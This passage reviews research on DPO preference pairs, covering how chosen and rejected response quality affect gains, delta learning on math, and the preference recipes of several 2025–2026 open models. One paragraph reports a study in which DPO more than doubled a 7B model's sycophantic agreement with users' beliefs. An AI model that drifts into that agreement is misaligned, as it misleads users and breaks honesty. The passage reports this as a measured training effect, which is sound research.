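DPO improves the policy even though the chosen responses are worse than the reference policy's own. If the rejected responses came from the reference policy instead, the formula would give the distribution of the chosen responses, and the share of good responses would fall to 40%. Pan and colleagues use this case to support their argument. The quality of the chosen responses therefore limits how good the policy can become when it learns to prefer them to its own output, but not when it learns to prefer them to something worse.

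Another theorem in the same paper covers a similar case, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating the rejected ones. When beta is small, DPO in this case is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. In the paper's experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods had close length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, at 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

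The main experiments also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, whose win rate was 12.7%. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so the researchers measured the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, and a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

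This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters on AlpacaEval 2, but it doesn't refute delta learning, because even the pairs of low and worst responses doubled the starting model's win rate. Geng and colleagues also found that the chosen response's quality matters up to a point, since pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B helped less than their quality gap would predict.

The findings differ mainly on what happens once the chosen responses are as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues found little further gain in their average of 11 benchmarks, whereas Pan and colleagues found a large effect on one chat benchmark. But on GSM8K, all seven of their UltraFeedback combinations scored between 78.6 and 80.8. The two studies measured quality on different scales, so we can't tell whether the low responses were better or worse than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own.

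Experiments on math problems support delta learning but complicate the explanation for it. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking whether any of the answers were correct. The trained model did about as well as when it was trained with checked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while supervised fine-tuning on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

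Lee and colleagues then used Nemotron-4B's solutions to make preference pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Mathematics accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the model learned to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and to 71.9% when both were incorrect. It also rose when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They attribute this to differences in the quality of the reasoning. It could also be a general effect of the training, so a gain of about a point from weak pairs is not enough to show that the model learned from the intended difference.

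### Preference pairs in recent open models

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a full training recipe that uses delta learning. The reasoning version went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The paper reports gains from all three stages, and that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), an Olmo 3 preference dataset contains 125,000 pairs from a larger and a smaller model, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. In the same study, the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user believes, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs that prefer the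 larger model's response produced a higher rate than training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The developers used Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, which contrast Qwen3-32B's reasoning with that of Qwen3-0.6B. The report says that DPO at first made the model less accurate, although the same recipe caused no such drop in a conventional model. The developers then turned off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the sub-networks, and they report that DPO now improved helpfulness and response quality while preserving reasoning.

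Other developers build pairs from the model's own responses. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt from the supervised model and scoring them with a judge model. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Because the same model writes both responses, its habits can't identify the chosen one, as they could if one model always wrote the chosen responses and another the rejected ones. The judge's biases can still make the chosen responses identifiable.

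The developers of Index SLM made more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. For safety, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes obtaining chosen refusals either from a person or by instructing the supervised model to refuse. The developers adopted the second method, which also avoids pairing a person's style with the model's.
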